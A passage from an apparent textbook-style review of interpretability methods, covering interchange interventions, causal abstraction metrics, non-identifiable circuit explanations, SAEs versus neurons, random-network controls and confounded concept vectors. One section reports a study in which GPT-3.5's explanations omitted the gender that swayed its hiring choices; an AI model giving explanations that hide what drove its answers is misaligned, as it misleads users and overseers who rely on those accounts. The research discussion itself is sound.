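An interchange intervention tests this for one variable and two inputs, a base and a source:

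1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of B₁.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give B₁ the value from the source, and note the answer.
3. Run the network on the source and save h₁ and h₂.
4. Run the network on the base with the saved activations patched in, and compare its answer with the algorithm's.

| | Base: (1, 0, 1, 1) | Source: (0, 0, 0, 1) | Base with B₁ from the source |
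|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, second pair | differ, match | match, differ | match, match |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |

Both inputs have the answer "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" for the patched run, and the network outputs "yes". This is a stricter test than checking whether a patch changes the output. IIA is the share of base–source pairs on which the patched network and the algorithm agree, and here it is 100% over all 256 pairs. If h₁ alone is taken to represent B₁, IIA is 66%, because h₁ is 0 both when the first pair matches and when it is (0, 1).

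In trained networks, a variable often doesn't correspond to any set of whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that for a network trained on this task, no grouping of neurons fitted the algorithm, but a rotation of the activations did. DAS searches for such a rotation. It applies a map φ to the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹.

Even a perfect IIA doesn't prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction. IIA checks only the output, so the intermediate variables may still be wrong, and the patches never test the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 metrics on ten simulated systems with known explanations, ranging from a gas to a microprocessor. It also constructed six cases in which a valid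 and an invalid explanation are hard to tell apart. IIA detected the invalid explanation in only two of them, while the paper's own metric detected it in all six, partly because that metric also scrambles the omitted parts to check that they don't matter.

Scrambling can push a system into states it never reaches by itself, and in one of the six cases this made the valid explanation look worse. Rare errors also take many random interventions to find. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number needed to refute it is proportional to 1/p.

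### Counting the explanations of a small network

A test that rejects wrong explanations may still accept several incompatible ones. This is the identification problem from the drug example, with an unknown algorithm instead of an unknown effect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied it in networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations.

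Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. One way to compute XOR is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to check whether either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. With up to three levels of logic gates, they counted 56 different formulas for XOR.

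They first searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. They then interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates by assigning every neuron a gate that fitted its activations. There was usually more than one way to do this. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as a 1, the neuron computes OR, but if we count only values above 0.7, it computes AND. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

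Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. In networks trained on a single logic gate, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

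Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on up to six gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, with no reliable change beyond that. A likely reason is that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity, so fewer of its parts are dispensable or open to reinterpretation.

Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more, so we can't tell from these two trends how many explanations to expect for them. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The totals overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one connection count as two explanations. The more worrying result is that two different algorithms both fitted perfectly.

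Méloux and colleagues took one step towards realistic data by studying a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits. If the whole network has any valid circuit, it therefore has at least 3,209. The narrow layers made this search possible, but a language model's layers are far wider.

Preferring the simplest explanation would shorten these lists, but in the experiments it always left more than one. It is also hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

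### Why any algorithm can fit any network

In the XOR network, each variable had to correspond to a group of whole neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can instead be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on every network that solves the task.

A variation on an example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. In the task with two pairs, let B₁ and B₂ be 1 for "match" and −1 for "differ". The right answer is then B₁ × B₂, with 1 for "yes". Suppose a network has two hidden units. The first, d₁, equals B₁, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the network answers "yes" if d₂ is positive. Patching d₁ alone does not change the answer, so the network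 does not appear to use the algorithm that combines two separate comparisons.

Now let φ(d₁, d₂) = (d₁, d₁ × d₂). The second new coordinate equals B₂, because B₁ × (B₁ × B₂) = B₂. Applying φ again restores the original activations. Take a base input whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't, and a source input whose first pair doesn't match.

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
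| Activations on the base input (d₁, d₂) | 1 | −1 |
| After applying φ | 1 | −1 |
| First coordinate replaced with the source's | −1 | −1 |
| After converting back with φ⁻¹ | −1 | 1 |

The answer changes from "no" to "yes", as the algorithm predicts for two pairs that both differ. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%. But the multiplication that combines B₁ and B₂ happens in φ⁻¹, which the researcher supplied, not in the network.

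The general theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
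- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. Only countably many activations can occur before a patch, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each activation new coordinates, any one of which identifies it. Each coordinate then contains all the information about the input, including the value of the variable it is supposed to represent.

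An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different runs. The mixture determines the values of the algorithm's variables, and therefore the answer the algorithm would give. The proof then defines φ⁻¹ so that it sends this mixture to an unused activation from which the rest of the network produces that answer. There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own activation.

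In effect, φ⁻¹ is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The network reaches the activations in the table only when someone patches that layer, so the construction resembles the hidden pathways that DAS sometimes finds. Allowing only activations that occur in ordinary runs would block this proof but would not exclude every such map. In the example with d₁ and d₂, the patched activation (−1, 1) also occurs in ordinary runs whenever both pairs differ.

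### Aligning an algorithm with random weights

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. For the IOI task, they tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They patched the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

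The nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA in every model with random weights, although these models could not do the task. In the largest model, the most flexible map had near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, but the model began to get the answers right only after about 3,000 steps. A map that scores this well in an untrained network must itself be supplying the algorithm.

The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, linear maps found the two comparisons much less clearly in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers.

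The maps also had limits. For the task with two pairs, one algorithm stores the first object and computes the answer from it and the other three. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the nonlinear ones. More importantly, the IOI maps had low IIA on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data. The maps had apparently learned how to make the later layers produce particular names but had not learned a rule that works for any name.

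### Fit and prediction

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough, almost any object implements any computation. Later philosophers added causal requirements to avoid this conclusion. Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, one that holds even with those requirements.

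They accept the result and keep the broad definition of implementation. They point out that even a contrived map gives a researcher control over the network, because it specifies which change to the activations will produce each result the algorithm predicts. But a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may still explain very little. People usually want to know what the network will do on new inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs.

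Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces by making two comparisons and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to solve it with arrows. A lookup table built from shapes and faces would give us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in another currency.

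Sutter and colleagues' result with unseen names supports this reply, because maps that had passed the usual test failed on those names. But if the reply is right, a high IIA on familiar inputs is no longer enough to show that an algorithm explains the network. Researchers also have to test the algorithm's predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't multiply two variables together, so this rules out the map in the example with d₁ and d₂. The architecture also gives a reason to expect linear codes. Layers begin by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by weight matrices, so they can easily read information that lies along a direction. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Geiger and colleagues knew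 of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model.

But smaller networks do sometimes use nonlinear codes. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment by Csordás and colleagues (2024) with recurrent networks that had to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position. A researcher who searched only linear maps could miss the position and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't encode it.

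Requiring the maps to be linear doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. DAS uses linear maps and can still find hidden pathways. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task. The 159 mappings in the XOR network didn't even need rotations. Linearity is a reasonable assumption, but a linear search can't confirm it because the search covers only linear maps.

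### Neurons, features and other units

Explanations also depend on how researchers divide the network into parts. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular theory was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they used to describe a network using more features than the network has neurons, hoping that each feature would stand for one concept.

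If these features were the network's real units, SAEs of different sizes should find the same ones. Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller one. So the smaller SAE was incomplete, and the larger one may be too, because the method gives no way to tell which size would produce a full list. The researcher's choice of size therefore partly determines which concepts the network appears to have.

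Some researchers have since returned to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, so wanting short explanations is not a reason to prefer SAEs.

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues made a broader case for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, based on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons caused the strong activations and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

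They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Texts written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

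This is good evidence that neurons are easier to understand than people thought, but not that they are the only understandable units. Random text is an easy comparison because even a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would separate texts about Colorado from most others. The simulations covered only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

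Another argument for neurons is that an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating the neurons' activations would therefore generally change the network's outputs, even if the surrounding weights were adjusted to compensate. Rotating the residual stream would leave the outputs the same, apart from some details of normalisation, if all the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match. The architecture therefore singles out neurons but not particular directions in the residual stream. A step of the network's algorithm may still involve many neurons at once.

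### Are causal variables always the analyst's choice?

A more radical view is that no set of units is the real one, because whoever studies a system chooses its variables. In an earlier example, units A and B both copied the input, and the output was 3A. We could instead describe the network with S = A + B and D = A − B, which makes the output 1.5S + 1.5D. The output then has two equally weighted causes, S and D, instead of the single cause A. Both descriptions give the right output for all activations of A and B.

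The explanations differ in what counts as a simple intervention. Changing S while holding D fixed is a simple intervention in one explanation, but in the other it means changing A and B together. Geiger and colleagues argue more generally that one can divide a system into different variables depending on which operations one treats as basic, and that any precise claim that a physical system carries out a computation starts from such a choice.

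This argument is correct, but it doesn't make every choice equally good. Once a researcher has fixed the variables and the interventions, the effects are facts about the network that she can get wrong. Evidence can also favour one choice of variables over another. If a set of units is more than a convenience, SAEs of different sizes and unrelated methods should keep finding it. Different methods can share a bias, so interventions on the units should also predict the network's behaviour on inputs not used to find them, and do so better than interventions on an equal number of rival units, including random directions. If random directions did just as well, the success would come from the method rather than the units.

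By this standard, SAE features have so far agreed poorly across SAEs of different sizes. The descriptions of neurons are good at predicting when those neurons are active, but a unit in an explanation also has to help predict what the whole network will do.

### Controls with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested a very large number of regions without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

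*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar checks. The basic one is to run the whole method on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which can't contain the learned mechanism under study. In one test, a probe trained on the activations of a random language model predicted fairly well whether film reviews were positive or negative. It could do so because the activations still carry information about the words in the review, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. SAEs trained on the activations of random transformers also produce features that look meaningful.

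The check can take the form of a statistical test. Suppose a method gives an IIA of 95% in a trained network. The researcher creates B copies with different random weights, trains a new alignment map for each, and counts the number k that score at least 95%. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks reaches 95%, p is 1/21, or about 4.8%, just below the conventional limit of 5%. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps for the IOI task would fail this test because they scored close to 100% in random networks.

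*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that passing is only weak evidence. A trained network may score higher than random ones because it has learned something related to the task, not because it uses the proposed algorithm. A low score can also mislead. The two smallest Pythia models had a lower IIA after training than with random weights, perhaps because their activations had become so similar to each other that the map could no longer extract the necessary information.

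The paper therefore recommends controls that test more specific alternatives. A researcher can randomize the weights of a single block of layers to see whether the result depends on what that block learned. Other controls include using a partly trained version of the network, rotating the activations at random, and shuffling the labels to check whether the method would fit even arbitrary ones. Several of these controls need little computation and no retraining, so they are practical for large models.

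To find out which algorithm a network uses, the most relevant alternatives are other algorithms. A researcher could write down several that solve the task, search for each with the same kind of map and the same amount of training, and report all that pass. The paper describes the general problem with an error function. If e is an explanation and q a question about the network, such as what a certain patch would do, then

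L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer, the answer according to e),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For interchange interventions, D is 0 if the answers agree and 1 if they don't, so L is 1 − IIA. The data identify an explanation only if a single candidate has the lowest error.

Researchers can narrow the set of explanations in two ways. They can run more kinds of test, which adds evidence and rules out any explanation whose predictions are wrong. They can also allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only those with linear maps, but this excludes the others by assumption. Sometimes neither method is enough. If a network contains two interchangeable copies of the same circuit, a preference for simplicity can't favour either copy, so researchers should report both.

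### When several explanations are harmless

Some researchers reply that having several explanations doesn't matter if each one helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe motion with different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists use whichever is easier for the problem and don't have to decide which is true.

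The reply is sound for explanations that agree on every question someone will ask. A network that compares the two pairs separately gives the same answers on all inputs as one that computes the answer directly from all four objects, so anyone who needs only the answers can use either description for either network. But if a fault damages the unit that stores B₁, only the first network will make mistakes.

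Redundant circuits create a similar problem. A description of any one circuit can correctly explain one way the network produces a behaviour, but an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour has to know about all the circuits that can produce it.

The reply also fails when explanations make the same predictions about the test inputs but different predictions about other inputs. If every harmful request in a test set is also rude, "the network refuses harmful requests" and "the network refuses rude requests" will pass the same tests, but only the first predicts that it will refuse a polite request for help with a crime.

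## Concepts that went together in the training data

If every harmful request in a test set is also rude, a researcher can easily fix the test set by adding polite requests for help with crimes. But if the network's training data had the same pattern, better tests may not be enough, because the network may never have learned to tell harm from rudeness.

In the network where units A and B both copied the input, patching removed the confounder because the researcher could set B directly. She can't set a concept directly, only change an activation or a text that she takes to represent it. If two concepts usually occur together, her change may affect both. Sometimes her prompts mix the concepts, and better prompts will fix this. But the network may also have learned one merged feature for both, in which case the mixture is in the network itself and isn't a measurement error.

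### A direction that carries two concepts

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the mean difference as a widely used way to find a direction v for a concept. The mean difference is the average activation over texts that show the concept minus the average over texts that don't.

Suppose the texts are reviews. Let s be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let t be 1 for a film review and −1 for a restaurant review. The two values of each variable are equally common, and s and t have correlation ρ. The activation is s·u + t·w, where u is the direction for sentiment and w is the direction for topic.

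| Review | Activation | Number in 100 if ρ = 0.8 | Number in 100 if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | u + w | 45 | 25 |
| Positive, restaurant | u − w | 5 | 25 |
| Negative, film | −u + w | 5 | 25 |
| Negative, restaurant | −u − w | 45 | 25 |

Among positive reviews, the average of t is ρ, so the average activation is u + ρw. Among negative reviews it is −u − ρw. The difference is

v = 2(u + ρw).

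At ρ = 0.8, steering along v moves the topic 80% as much as the sentiment. Balanced prompts have ρ = 0 and give 2u, which changes only the sentiment. Researchers without matched negative examples commonly subtract the average of all the texts instead. This gives u + ρw, which is half as long as v but contains the same mixture of sentiment and topic.

She can also get 2u from the unbalanced reviews by comparing positive and negative reviews of films, doing the same for restaurants, and averaging the two differences. The hospital used this method when it compared patients with the same blood pressure status, and it has the same weaknesses here. If ρ is 1, there are no positive restaurant reviews to compare, so the positivity assumption fails. She also has to know that topic is the confounder and label the reviews by topic.

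Small correlations can add up. Suppose 50 other concepts each have a correlation of only 0.1 with sentiment, and all the directions are perpendicular and equally long. The unwanted part of the vector is then √(50 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.71 times as long as the sentiment part. Balancing the prompts for one or two obvious concepts would remove little of it.

### Removing a concept or replacing it

Another way to separate concepts is to edit a text so that only one of them changes. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) was an early explanation of why this is necessary and hard. It uses the example of a program that judges whether a news article is positive or negative. Articles about a controversial politician tend to contain strong adjectives, so a correlation between the politician's name and the program's judgment can't show whether the program responds to the politician or to the adjectives.

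Deleting a person's name from an article may not help, because the rest of the text often reveals who it is about. Feder and colleagues therefore changed the network's representation instead of the text. They trained a second version of the language model BERT to remove information about one concept while keeping information about others correlated with it, then compared the predictions made using each version. The researcher has to list the concepts to preserve, so the result depends on her assumptions about how the concepts are related.

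Language models can now edit the texts. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used GPT-4o to do this in a study of whether models' explanations mention what really influenced their answers. They define the effect of a concept C on question x as

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL(answers to x with C changed to c′ ‖ answers to x),

where c′ runs over the other possible values of C and D_KL is the KL divergence. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left the rest unchanged, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

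The researchers also tried removing information. They point out that if an edit deletes a person's race from a question, the model may infer it from the person's name. Suppose the answer depends on the model's estimate of race, on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimate is 1 when the text states the race and 0.8 when the text gives only the name. Deleting the stated race lowers the estimate by only 0.2, whereas removing every clue to race would lower it by 1, to 0. Replacing the stated race with the other one lowers the estimate by 2, to −1, if the model relies on the statement rather than the name.

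One medical question describes a patient as anorexic, but also says that she refuses hospital meals and calls herself fat. Removing the word "anorexic" had an effect of at most 0.04 on any of three models, although every explanation cited the eating disorder. The explanations could have been wrong about what mattered, or the models could have inferred the disorder from the other details. Matton and colleagues think such inference is less of a problem when a concept is replaced rather than removed. This is plausible, but they did not test it on the medical questions, where they only removed concepts.

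Replacing a concept and removing it can also test different things, as resampling and zero ablation do for activations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were asked which of two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. Both models nearly always declined to choose. When the researchers removed the mentions of wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, so mentioning wealth had apparently made the models cautious. The researchers also swapped which man was rich, and GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was the rich one.

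Even when a replacement succeeds, researchers must still choose which effect to measure. Changing an applicant's stated race but not the name measures the effect of the statement. An employer who wants to know how a model treats real applicants may need to change both, because they usually go together in applications. Matton and colleagues propose such joint edits for future work.

### SAEs trained on correlated concepts

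Unlike balancing and editing, SAEs don't require a list of concepts to separate, which makes them attractive when nobody knows what the confounders are. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs can find known concepts that are correlated.

The experiment used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled with its voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Repeating some of the sentences made it possible to set any correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were already trained and did not change. Only the SAEs and probes learned from the correlated sentences, so the experiment is about concepts that occur together in the analyst's data, not features that a network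 has merged.

For each value of each concept, the researchers found the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations to get a score. Probes, which learn from labels, scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9 between the concepts. Their score was stable up to 0.5 and then declined. Most SAEs scored considerably lower than probes.

This score is lenient because a completely merged feature can still do fairly well. If a feature equals s + t, and s and t are unrelated in the test sentences, its correlation with each is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A more detailed analysis found that most SAE features responded to only one concept, but a concept was usually spread over about ten features.

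Mueller and colleagues then steered the model with the best feature for each value, setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used probes on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. Selectivity is the change for the intended value divided by the sum of the changes for the values of all other concepts, ignoring signs. The table shows the averages.

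| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, ρ = 0.1 | Pythia-70M, ρ = 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, ρ = 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the standard type) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between texts) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine other values, so on average each moved only about half as much as the intended one, but this is still far from changing one concept and leaving the others alone.

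Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons and raised it in the other four. Correlations in the SAEs' training data therefore can't be the main reason for the side effects. Setting a feature to five times its maximum probably pushes the network outside its natural distribution, which may cause some of the side effects. Another possible reason is that the feature that best detects a concept in the input is not the one that best controls it in the output.

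The features also had almost no interaction effects. Steering with two features at once changed the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. But additive effects need not be selective. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the log-odds of "science" and 1 to the log-odds of "positive", and another adds 0.5 and 2. Steering with both adds 2.5 and 3, so the interaction is zero even though each feature changes both concepts.

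### How concepts have to vary

Causal representation learning is the study of when researchers can recover the variables behind a set of observations. Without assumptions they can't, because different sets of variables fit the same data equally well, as happens with SAEs. Researchers therefore add assumptions under which only one set fits, apart from the order and scale of its variables.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove such a result for an autoencoder trained on the difference between the activations of two texts. Whatever the texts have in common drops out of the difference. The autoencoder has to rebuild each difference from as few concept changes as possible. It recovers the direction of every concept that varies if these conditions hold:

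- The network encodes concepts linearly, and no varying concept's direction is a combination of the others.
- For any two concepts, some pairs of texts change the first without the second, and some change the second without the first.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so they do not keep to fixed proportions.

An example shows why this works. Suppose sentiment changes by α along direction u, and topic changes by β along direction w. One autoencoder uses the correct directions, u and w, and another uses u and the mixture u + w. Both can rebuild every difference, but they need different numbers of changes.

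| What differs between the texts | Difference in activation | Changes needed with u and w | Changes needed with u and u + w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | αu | 1 | 1 |
| Topic | βw | 1 | 2 |
| Both | αu + βw | 2 | 2 |

When only the topic differs, the second autoencoder needs an extra change, because it has to represent βw as β(u + w) − βu. A preference for few changes therefore selects the correct directions. If no pair of texts differed only in topic, the two autoencoders would need the same number of changes, and the data would not favour either. The third condition matters because if α always equalled β, the second autoencoder could represent a change in both concepts as a single change.

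In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues use the same two concepts, sentiment and topic, to explain what happens when the second condition fails. If sentiment and topic always change together in natural texts, the autoencoder recovers quantities that represent neither concept separately. The two can be strongly correlated without violating the condition, as long as some pairs of texts differ in one but not the other. The condition resembles positivity, which also requires certain cases to exist but not to be common.

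On a dataset with two correlated concepts, the sparse shift autoencoder's features had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a linear probe. The dataset was close to ideal for the method because the texts in each pair differed in at most one of the two concepts. On more realistic texts about refusal and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), the autoencoder scored 0.62 and 0.71, while probes trained on labels scored 0.90 and 1.00, so labels are probably worth using when they are available.

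Mueller and colleagues found that this type of autoencoder's score stayed stable even when two concept values had a correlation of 1, and they write that its theory predicts this. But two values with a correlation of 1 always change together, and the second condition excludes that case. The stable score may instead reflect how well a merged feature can score on their measure.

The first condition is the hardest to check, because it assumes that the network gives each concept its own direction. If the network represents two concepts with the same direction, no choice of text pairs can separate them.

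### When the network has merged two concepts

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks store more features than they have dimensions, describes how a network can merge two features. If the features are correlated and the network has room for only one number, it stores their sum and drops their difference. When their correlation is ρ, the sum contains (1 + ρ)/2 of the total variation. At ρ = 0.8 that is 90%, so merging them loses little when space is limited. In an experiment with three pairs of correlated features, the features in each pair had separate but neighbouring directions when they were rare, and merged into a single direction as they became more common.

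Suppose a network stores only m = (s + t)/2. With balanced prompts, the average of m is 0.5 when s is 1 and −0.5 when s is −1, a difference of 1. The difference for t is also 1. The vectors for the two concepts are identical, so steering one always steers the other. In the example with reviews, balanced prompts gave two different vectors, 2u and 2w. Comparing the vectors from balanced prompts is therefore a simple test for a merged feature, although it covers only the layer the researcher looks at.

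Two features can also overlap without merging completely. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had treated overlap between features as noise that a network should minimise. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap can help when words occur together, because "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas". Leaving aside a constant term, the network reads feature i as

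max(0, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ),

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and the sum covers all the other words. Let ‖wᵢ‖² be 0.7 for "Christmas" and its overlap with "December" be 0.3. If both words are present, the reading is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is correct. If only "Christmas" is present, it is 0.7. Steering "December" up by 1 raises the reading for "Christmas" by 0.3, and no improvement in the prompts will prevent this. Prieto and colleagues note that the arrangement works less well on texts whose correlations differ from those in training.

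Their networks are much simpler than language models, but steering in language models also spreads to related concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered mathematical concepts in texts about a narrower concept that falls under them. The steered concept moved more than its relatives on average, but its median rank among 136 concepts was only between 17th and 48th. This result alone can't show whether the features overlap in the network or whether the vectors picked up other concepts from the texts used to build them.

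A merged feature may also come from the SAE itself. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts even if the network represents them separately. Suppose "dog" is present in 25% of activations, a fifth of these also contain "poodle", and "poodle" never occurs without "dog". The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with a single feature could represent "dog" perfectly and ignore "poodle", which would give an average squared error of 0.05. If the feature instead combines "dog" with 0.24 times as much "poodle", the error falls to 0.038. Training therefore favours the mixture, and the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

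If the second feature tends to occur without the first, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of the second. An SAE with enough features to represent both learned the correct directions for features that were merely correlated. To look for the same problem in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, continued training, and measured how far the old features shifted along the directions of the new ones. The shift was largest in small SAEs but exceeded the level expected by chance at every size up to 65,536 features. A researcher should therefore check with balanced prompts, which don't depend on an SAE, before concluding that a network has merged two concepts.

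### What inputs that separate the concepts reveal

Suppose a network learned when to refuse from data in which every harmful request was rude and every harmless one was polite. Let s be 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and let t be 1 for rude requests and −1 for polite ones. The network refuses if its score is above zero. Four possible scores agree on all the training data:

| Score | Harmful and rude | Harmless and polite | Harmful but polite | Harmless but rude |
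|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | refuses | complies | refuses | complies |
| t | refuses | complies | complies | refuses |
| (s + t)/2 + 0.1 | refuses | complies | refuses | refuses |
| (s + t)/2 − 0.1 | refuses | complies | complies | complies |

It makes sense to say that a network with the score s uses harm and not rudeness. A polite request for help with a crime gives s = 1, a value the network computed throughout training, and the rest of the network treats it as before, so the mechanism this input reveals was already operating during training.

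The last two networks have a merged feature, (s + t)/2, which was always 1 or −1 in training. Both kinds of new input make it 0, so the constant, 0.1 or −0.1, determines the answer. Any constant between −1 and 1 would have fitted the training data. The new inputs therefore show how the network extrapolates, not that it had been using one concept rather than the other. A researcher who tried only polite harmful requests would wrongly conclude that the third network responds to harm alone, so she would also need to try rude harmless ones.

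The extrapolation is also a fact about the network, since its weights were fixed before anyone wrote the new input. Someone who only wants to predict refusals can ignore the distinction, but it matters for explaining why the network refused the rude, harmful requests it was trained on. In the networks with a merged feature, that feature caused the refusals, and there is no further fact about whether harm or rudeness did.

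Joshi and colleagues compare hidden structure to two iron filings that look and weigh the same until a magnet shows that one is magnetised. The comparison fits the networks with the scores s and t, which differed internally before anyone separated the concepts. It fits a merged feature less well, because that network has no separate variable for harm for a test to find.

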